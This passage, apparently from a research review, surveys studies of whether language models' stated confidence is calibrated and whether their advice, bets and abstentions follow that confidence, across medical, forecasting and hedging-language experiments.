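The reader also has to know her own losses, which is reasonable to expect if the text contains a forecast. If she reads "There's about an 80% chance that the fault is in the gearbox", she can combine that with what she knows about her savings and how much she would mind a breakdown. "You should probably have the gearbox repaired" already combines a forecast with somebody's guess about those things, and she can't separate the two. In terms of the theorem, the model has made the decision for her using a loss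 function that she never sees.

A more technical assumption is that the correct answer doesn't depend on what the user asked or what the model wrote. This is safe for a diagnosis, since a patient either has condition A or doesn't, whatever is written in the note. But advice can change the outcome it is about. A student who reads that she will probably fail her exam may study harder or give up, and either response changes her chances.

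Finally, the guarantee applies to a particular reader. Many of the trained model's hedges were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, and Band and colleagues leave more ambiguous phrases to future work. The doctors Griebenow and colleagues surveyed differed widely in how many patients they would treat on a weak recommendation, so a "probably" that works for one reader may not work for another.

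The theorem is therefore a good reason to include calibrated forecasts in advice, but a much weaker reason to think that a model trained to include them will also recommend actions with the right degree of firmness.

### Diagnosis and treatment

A 2024 medical study offers a fairly direct comparison between confidence about facts and confidence about actions. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on diagnosis ("what does this patient have?") and on treatment selection ("what should the doctor do?"). The questions came from three sets:

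| Question set | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 179 | 239 |
| Case reports from a medical journal | 200 | 0 |
| Cases written by doctors for the study | 54 | 51 |

The models answered in free text, and two physicians marked each answer, with a third settling disagreements. The researchers compared three kinds of confidence. They asked the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100, they used the token probabilities of the answer, and they measured how well 15 answers to the same question agreed with each other. Agreement usually worked best. For each model, the best agreement measure had the following AUROC:

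| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Nearly all the measures separated right answers from wrong ones better on diagnosis than on treatment, and the exception came from Llama 3. For Llama 2, confidence in a treatment was only slightly better than chance at this. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more text about diagnosis. Alternatively, treatment questions may have several partly correct answers but only one that counts as best. If so, the problem is partly in the marking, because a model can be justifiably confident in a treatment that works and still get no credit when the answer key lists a different one.

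Some of the advantage of diagnosis may come from mixing question sets of different difficulty. The journal cases were all diagnosis questions, and the models got only 14% to 32% of them right, compared with 22% to 69% of the exam questions. The diagnosis scores appear to combine the two sets. A confidence measure can get a good AUROC on such a mixture just by giving lower confidence to the journal cases, without distinguishing right from wrong answers within either set. The study also checked calibration only for diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether an "80%" on a treatment is less accurate than an "80%" on a diagnosis.

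A newer comparison gives less support to the idea that treatment questions pose a special problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) sorted 1,810 medical exam questions into six types and tested ten open models, using agreement between repeated answers as their main measure of confidence. Confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types, but treatment wasn't one of them. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 69% on diagnosis, 68% on treatment, and 61% on procedures and operations.

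Testoni and Calixto also had three of the models produce sets of answers meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Two models' sets included it slightly more often for treatment than for diagnosis, and the third model's did so slightly less often (92.2% for treatment against 95.3% for diagnosis). One possible reason for the difference from the 2024 study is that these models were given four answer options. An exam writer normally makes sure that only one of the four is defensible, which removes most of the partly correct treatments that a model might suggest in free text. Asking for advice is more like the 2024 study, because nobody has prepared the options.

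Newer models are better calibrated on medical questions overall. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, reused the 2024 study's prompt for rating confidence on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, but 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Boie and colleagues did not separate diagnosis from treatment, but average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where models were overconfident. They suggest that questions in that field may depend more on context or have less clear-cut answers, which would make them more like requests for advice. However, accuracy was also lowest in that field, and they did not control for difficulty.

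Difficulty could explain other results too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of their time were overconfident on clinical problems that they often got wrong. Such overconfidence is a serious weakness in a medical adviser, but it also appears on hard questions unrelated to advice, such as the open mathematical problems in the study by Khaitan and colleagues.

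### Rating one answer and comparing two

Someone choosing between repairing their car and buying a used one needs to know which is better, and a separate confidence estimate for each option may not show this. If a model gives each option a 70% chance of working out, and 70% of such options do, its estimates are calibrated but give the person no reason to prefer either.

*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested whether training a model on one of two confidence tasks improves its performance on the other. In the single-question task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it saw two questions and said which it was more likely to answer correctly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia. They based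 the training targets on how often each model's repeated answers agreed. They then tested the models on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

Training on single questions generally helped on the new subjects. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE on legal questions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. The medical results cover cases where the training task and the test task differed. Each pair in the last column contains one question the model answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly, and the column gives how often the model picks the one it answers correctly.

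| Training of GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, single questions | ECE, single questions | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Single questions | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Comparisons | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

Training on comparisons did not improve single-question confidence on these questions. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that transfer also fails in the other direction, but their table suggests it is unreliable rather than absent. Training on single questions raised correct comparisons from 0.66 to 0.74, a statistically significant gain. The gain on legal questions was not significant, and the score on common misconceptions fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44. When the researchers checked whether a model picked the question on which its repeated answers agreed more, training on single questions gave no benefit on any of the three subjects.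 Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini broader gains, but it improved Llama's comparisons no more than training on comparisons alone.

Choosing between options resembles the comparison task because both depend on a ranking. If comparing is a partly separate skill from stating confidence in single answers, a developer who trains a model to be calibrated on single answers can't assume it will rank options well. The resemblance is limited, though, because the two questions in each pair were unrelated and the model only had to judge its own knowledge. A person choosing between a repair and a used car also has to weigh the costs. Advice may therefore be harder than either task, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test it.

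### Missing information

Advisers often work with incomplete information, and a good one notices what is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions in two ways.

In one test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Average confidence barely changed, falling from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one for GPT-5, and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems unfair for GPT-5, because they had not removed any clinical details and its accuracy stayed at about 83%. Lowering its confidence because of the warning would have made it less well calibrated. GPT-4o was overconfident with or without the warning.

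The other test had more worrying results. The researchers replaced the right answer among the four options with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option in 38% of cases and GPT-5 in only 19%. But GPT-5 lowered its average confidence to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less accurate, but its confidence would have given a reader more warning of its errors.

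Even here, the description of the patient was as complete as before. A doctor might reasonably have objected that the information was sufficient but the right answer wasn't on the list. The test shows that models tend to accept the options they are given. This matters for advice because someone who asks whether to repair her car or replace it may have overlooked a better option. The test doesn't show whether a model would notice that she forgot to mention the car's age.

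*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model was usually right and somewhat underconfident. It was overconfident on cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, where its confidence averaged 72.8% and its accuracy was 44.4%. That accuracy figure comes from only nine answers, four of them right, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

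### The same odds in different words

In most of these experiments, a model could fail because it didn't know the facts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* by stating the probability in the prompt. They wrote 240 scenarios about whether to take an action, such as starting a treatment or making an investment. The scenarios covered health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each had versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. They worded the same chance either as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as a loss ("40% chance of not achieving the favorable outcome"). Seven models had to recommend the action, recommend against it or answer "uncertain".

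Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. Most changes went from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases) when the wording switched from gain to loss. So the wording mainly affected whether the model gave a definite answer, which is what a hedge on a recommendation is supposed to convey. The models also rated their confidence higher with the loss wording, by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

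The share of comparisons in which the recommendation changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%. Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because in a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers to different wordings disagreed much more than repeated answers to the same wording. Three people also rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. They found the advice more directive with the loss wording but saw no clear difference in how certain it sounded.

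Zhang and colleagues varied only how the probability was presented, and putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changes in the follow-up from 34.2% to 6.7%. This suggests that most of the effect comes from the presentation of the number, and that developers could remove much of it without retraining the model. Some of the changes may still be defensible, because a person who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about failing, and an adviser who notices this isn't necessarily wrong to become more cautious.

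### Recommendations or harder questions

In these experiments, only Zhang and colleagues asked models questions without an answer key about whether somebody should take an action. The treatment questions in the medical studies are recommendations in form, but an exam writer has already decided which treatment is best for a typical patient, so a model doesn't have to find out what this patient wants. The remaining experiments mostly test whether models stay calibrated on unfamiliar, difficult or badly posed questions. They give good reason to expect that a model will be less well calibrated on the facts behind advice than on trivia, but they provide little evidence about the further step from those facts to a recommendation.

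Zhang and colleagues test whether calibration on questions carries over to advice, and their results are the best evidence here that calibrated factual answers don't guarantee calibrated advice. But their scenarios had no right answers, so they could measure only consistency, and a model that answered "uncertain" to every scenario would have got a perfect score. If each scenario also gave numbers for what the person could gain or lose, the action threshold would determine the right answer, and researchers could check whether models recommend more firmly as the case for acting gets stronger.

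## Whether a model's choices follow its stated confidence

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the faulty car, "You should have the gearbox repaired. I'm about 70% sure that's the problem." She will naturally assume that the 70% estimate is the reason for the advice, and that the advice would have been different at 30%. But the model might have recommended the repair at 30% too. In that case, even if its percentages were perfectly calibrated, she couldn't use them to judge why it gave this advice or how seriously to take it.

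It's hard to test directly whether a model's advice follows its stated confidence. Researchers have instead given models choices to make, such as whether to place a bet or whether to answer a question, and compared those choices with the models' confidence. A mismatch is called an action-belief gap.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, introduced the term and tested seven models for the gap: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. Depending on the test, they measured confidence by asking the model for a probability, by reading the token probabilities when it judged a statement true or false, or by counting how often 100 repeated answers agreed.

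One test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three leading AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each model gave its confidence that the event would happen. In a separate prompt, it received the market's probability and had to bet from an imaginary $100.

The right bet follows from the market's probability and the model's. If the market gives an event 40%, a dollar on "yes" pays $2.50 if it happens. A model that puts the chance at 70% should expect to get back $1.75 per dollar, so it should bet all $100 on "yes" to maximize its expected money. Some prompts instead specified logarithmic utility, which makes losing everything unacceptable, and the right bet is then $50.

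In every setting, each model bet on the side its confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

Most of the models could bet sensibly in a control test where the market put a fair coin's chance of landing heads at 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always picked the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every amount right. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, picked the wrong side in two of its four bets.

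The coin test doesn't rule out the possibility that the model bet in line with a new estimate. The Metaculus betting prompt told the model to form an estimate and showed it the market's probability, which the earlier question about confidence had not included. Moving partway toward the market's probability would not change which side to bet on, but a small random change could if the first estimate was already close to the market's. The experiment shows that a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its bets, but it can't show whether the model bet against its estimate or changed the estimate first.

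Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool. In the prompt, they described the tool as reliable and told the models to use it only if unsure. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, they set no confidence threshold for searching. Instead, they sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the models answered without searching more often as confidence rose. They scored this relationship on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to 0, including Mistral's when it stated its confidence in words or numbers.

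In the last test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should back down more readily when it is less confident. On the same scale, averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17, so if anything it gave up its more confident answers more easily. GPT-4o defended its answers largely in line with its confidence, even though its bets often contradicted that confidence, so the gap between confidence and choices does not look like a fixed trait of a model.

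Averaged over all the tests, the correlation between models' consistency and their calibration was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency is largely separate from calibration. They may be right, but each correlation is based on at most seven models, and one on only three. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The individual correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

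### The same decision at every penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a simpler choice between answering a question and abstaining. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt included the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, minus λ points for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The penalty λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 9% when λ is 0.1 and 99% when λ is 100.

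The models answered almost every question, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5 nano was an extreme case. On graduate-level science questions with penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 67.5%, below the threshold for answering, which was at least 91%. At that average confidence and a penalty of 10, answering loses 2.6 points on average, while abstaining loses nothing. The model's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time. Telling the models to abstain when their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

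Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. This is what a calibrated model should do, and an appendix calls it desirable, although the paper's abstract presents it as a second failure. As in the mushroom example, the harm from a mistake should affect the decision but not the probability, so the failure is that the decision didn't change.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how the models would have scored if an outside rule had withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table shows average scores at penalties of 10 or more for four of the ten models. Each score is divided by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties don't dominate the averages.

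| Model | Very hard expert questions: own decisions | Outside rule | Graduate-level science: own decisions | Outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The rule helped a lot, but on the very hard questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below 0, which is what a model that never answered would get. They were badly overconfident on these questions, with an ECE of at least 0.47, so the answers that cleared the threshold still lost points on average. GPT-5 nano probably came closest to 0 because its confidence was low enough for the rule to withhold nearly all its answers. An outside rule can improve decisions about when to answer, but it still needs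 the model's confidence to be calibrated.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded their stated confidence and their token confidence, rescaling the latter to improve its calibration. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry.

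GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was more likely to abstain when its token confidence in the first round had been lower, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's difficulty or of how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. Still, confidence alone predicted abstention only loosely, scoring 0.106 on a scale from 0 (a prediction that ignores the question) to 1 (a perfect prediction).

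Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing Gemma 3's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). They took the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions as a direction that represents confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 7.0% when they pushed its activations toward high confidence, and 66.5% when they pushed them toward low confidence.

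This is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so that gap is nearly the same thing as the decision. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in nearly the same quantity. The experiment shows that the choice depends on something researchers can find and change inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of certainty controls the choice.

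In the final phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, such as 60%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option.

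Stated confidence is closer to a hedge than token confidence is. It also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. But it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear what stated confidence was measuring.

### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether the choices of eight models follow their stated confidence. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to say "I don't know".

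Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or withhold it better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. Token confidence showed no reliable difference between the two.

Stated confidence can predict commitment better than correctness even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right and commits whenever the estimate is above 70%. The estimate will then predict commitment perfectly but correctness only moderately. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from token confidence. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

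Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit, separate from any estimate of correctness. It could also be a persistent error in the model's estimate of its own correctness, which would affect both its stated confidence and its later decision. The residual analysis does not clearly distinguish the two. In either case, stated confidence and the later choice share a factor that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

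Gemma 4's activations also provide evidence of this. A simple classifier that read them just after the model answered, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was 0.66.

The result is less clear for reasoning models. Their stated confidence also predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases. But their uncertainty is spread over a long text, so the token probability of the final answer is a poor benchmark. In four of the seven cases with both measures, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did.

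A chatbot might say that it is 90% sure about the gearbox and firmly recommend the repair. Its confidence and its advice would match, but they could match because they share the same error, so the match is not a reason to trust either. For someone asking for advice, this is nearly the opposite of the problem that Pal and colleagues describe.

### How far the results conflict

The four studies used different choices and different tests of consistency.

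| Study | Choice | What counts as consistent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Bet, search or back down | Betting on the favored side; searching and backing down more at low confidence | Mixed, and different from task to task |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer or abstain, with a stated penalty | Abstaining below the exact threshold | Almost no abstention |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Answer or abstain, with a warning or a stated threshold | Abstaining more at low confidence | Clear but loose relationship |
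| Kumaran | Commit to an earlier answer or withdraw it | Lower stated confidence in withdrawn answers | Closer relationship than with correctness |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these tests measure different things. A model that abstained below 77% confidence whatever the penalty would do well in both Kumaran studies, because its choices would vary with its confidence. It would do badly on RiskEval, because its threshold would not change with the stakes. Advice requires a model to act on its confidence and to adjust its threshold to the stakes.

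But this doesn't explain why the RiskEval models hardly abstained, while GPT-4o abstained on more than half of its questions. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer", even when they also told it to abstain if unsure, whereas Kumaran and colleagues encouraged caution. Gemma's response to the paraphrases shows how much wording can matter. Dropping Llama and choosing an effective prompt for Gemma were reasonable for studying how abstention works, but these choices make the study a poor guide to how often models abstain when they should.

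The models may also have trouble turning a penalty into a confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage, while the RiskEval models had to work it out from the penalty. Requests for advice are more like the RiskEval prompt, since people may say what they stand to lose but don't say "recommend the repair only if you are more than 85% sure".

### Newer models

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave the same models both kinds of instruction. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to decide which patients to test for chronic kidney disease, identify the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predict the results of social science experiments.

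For each case, the models gave a probability and made a series of decisions. The thresholds for acting ranged from 5% to 33%, and the researchers expressed each one in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win two points if the event occurred and lose one if it didn't.

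GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the intended thresholds, and its decisions depended little on the wording. Weaker models' thresholds varied with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting a decision as all of the model's other responses to the case combined.

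This is good evidence that the gap narrows as models improve, and deciding whether to test a patient resembles giving advice much more than answering a quiz does. It doesn't show that the problem in RiskEval is solved, because these probabilities were about events described in the prompt rather than the model's own answers. A model could handle a patient's risk sensibly and still answer questions it should decline, especially if its training rewarded answering. Earlier evidence on how models make decisions that depend on their own abilities is mildly encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about taking on contracts were approximately rational given their self-reported chances of success.

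Part of the gap in earlier studies may come from asking for confidence and choices in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two of their models reason about the same case several times and give several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In an ordinary chatbot reply, the hedge and the recommendation follow the same reasoning, so they should match better than these experiments suggest. A result from Pal and colleagues also supports this. Asking three open models to end each answer with a percentage raised their consistency under challenge by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated answers, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

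Reasoning may also help. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze. They use "belief-action gap" differently, to mean how much value a move loses compared with the best move, given what the model's activations indicate about its position. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned. In three examples of failure, however, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way.

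A hedge can be consistent with a decision and still leave out some of the information behind it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision. If the probability reflects everything relevant that the model can tell about the patient, then among patients given the same probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. The decisions did help, so the stated probabilities were incomplete, but for the strongest models the decisions added little information.

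In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They compared the probability a model gave before seeing any costs with the one it gave alongside its decision, then checked whether the decision followed from the second probability. Both explanations that the Metaculus bets left open applied to these models. They changed their probabilities when only the costs had changed, and they also made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given.

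Training on the decision rule made the models much more consistent, often even in fields and wordings that were not in the training data. The researchers were not trying to make the models' probabilities more accurate, since they used each model's own earlier estimates as the targets.

Yamin and colleagues also trained models on prompts that left out a cost. One prompt gives the cost of failing to help a student who then drops out, but not the cost of helping a student who would have stayed anyway. The correct response gives the probability that the student will drop out, points out the missing cost and makes no decision. The models learned to do this, but they made worse decisions when the prompt gave both costs. The woman with the gearbox also leaves out a cost if she asks whether to repair her car without giving the price of the repair.

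## How models word their advice

A model that gives the gearbox a 70% chance of being at fault has to put that into words. "Probably", "most likely" and "I'd start with the gearbox" would each give the woman a slightly different impression. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the intended confidence. The hedges come from a dictionary that lists estimates of how much confidence each one conveys. An ordinary chatbot produces the hedge along with the rest of the sentence, without such a dictionary, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the hedge corresponds to.

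### Faithful and calibrated hedges

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, and calibrated if it matches how often such statements are true. If a chatbot says a car's fault is "almost certainly" in the gearbox, and names the gearbox in 19 of 20 fresh attempts at the same question, the hedge is faithful. But it is badly calibrated if only half of the cars the chatbot describes this way have a faulty gearbox.

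In the reverse case, a model says "I'm about 60% sure" of every diagnosis and is right 60% of the time, so its hedges are calibrated. But it may name the same part in every attempt for one car and a different part each time for another, and its wording doesn't reflect the difference.

The woman mostly needs calibration, because she wants to know about her car rather than the chatbot. But researchers can measure faithfulness without an answer key. They could ask a model twenty times whether to repair the car and see how often its recommendation changes. For most advice, this is much easier than finding out whether the recommendation was right.

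Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness claim by claim. They estimate the model's confidence in a claim from how well 20 further answers to the same question support it. A second language model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and these ratings agree moderately well with human ones. For an answer with *N* claims, faithfulness is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|.$$

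Suppose an answer states flatly that the gearbox is faulty (decisiveness 1) and adds that the clutch "may" be worn (0.5). If 60% of the further answers support the first claim and 50% support the second, the gaps are 0.4 and 0, and *F* is 0.8.

A model's overall score is the average of *F*, with every level of confidence given equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because the gap between 1 and a confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.5 on average. A model that words everything with a decisiveness of 0.5 gets 0.75, because the average gap is then 0.25. Middling scores are therefore hard to interpret, since a model can reach 0.75 without varying its wording at all.

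The model's "own uncertainty" is also only an estimate. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it in three ways on the same written reasoning. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.61 from token probabilities, 0.70 from repeated sampling, and 0.82 from a method that also uses the model's activations. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, and only 11% of its final answers were right. So its wording was more cautious than any of the three estimates of its confidence, but still far too confident given the facts. (This comparison is rough, because the three estimates use different scales and the wording comes from the reasoning steps and not the final answers.)

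### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's confidence phrases can be useful even if their accuracy differs from what people would expect. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were always right 65% of the time, a developer could translate the phrase into that figure. Tian and colleagues did something similar when they converted GPT-4's phrases into measured frequencies. Such a translation is useful for advice only if each phrase's accuracy stays the same across subjects.

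Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. Each model had to add one phrase about its confidence to every answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers, 20 of which were right, so the phrase corresponded to about 65% accuracy.

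When they used such values to predict accuracy on new questions from the same set, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 8%. On the other sets it averaged 18%, slightly worse than the 17% for percentages that the models stated directly. Even the order of the phrases changed from set to set, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same order on every set and 0 means no relationship. Small samples don't explain this, because the order was no more stable among phrases that a model had used at least 100 times.

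Answers that used a given phrase were mostly more accurate on question sets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Fairly certain" therefore seems to mean something like "about as reliable as usual for this kind of question". Someone who learns to trust a chatbot's "fairly certain" on trivia could be badly misled when she asks about a contract. Stronger models had less of this problem, and GPT-4o's error rose only from 9% to 12%.

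Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether the phrases a model uses to express uncertainty track its own confidence, measured by agreement between its repeated answers. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting confidence from a phrase was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

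The order of the phrases looked more stable here, with a correlation of 0.86 between datasets for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases were among the most stable in the study, but the confidence behind them hardly differed between phrases, so they could not have shifted much.

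### Training models to hedge faithfully

The *MetaFaith* experiments covered 16 models and ten datasets, including trivia, unanswerable questions, science and mathematics. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54. They usually sounded almost completely certain, even when their repeated answers to the same question disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, and the wording of the request mattered little.

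Methods for improving factual calibration didn't reliably make a model's hedges reflect its own uncertainty. One method reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on trivia from 0.57 to 0.13, and another reduced it to 0.21.

MetaFaith uses a language model to write instructions for another model. The most successful instructions describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges. On trivia, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Human raters preferred MetaFaith answers 83% of the time over answers written after a simple request to express uncertainty.

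Instructions that kept the examples but dropped the talk of self-awareness raised the score to 0.69, so about two thirds of the gain came from showing the model how to hedge. A model that hedged everything by half would also score 0.75, so that score doesn't prove that the hedges became more informative. Two other findings give some reason to suspect they didn't. Liu and Cohan tried an instruction of this kind on four models, and in all four the levels of confidence behind different hedges became more alike. Gani and colleagues found that such instructions largely failed to help reasoning models.

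In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence score that matched how well its repeated answers agreed. A second model then rewrote the answer, replacing the scores with suitable hedges. A developer can adapt the hedges to a different audience without repeating the expensive first stage.

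In the first stage, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that earned an above-average reward. The model also had to predict how faithful its confidence scores were. If *F*<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction and *F*<sub>true</sub> is the measured value, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{true}})^2.$$

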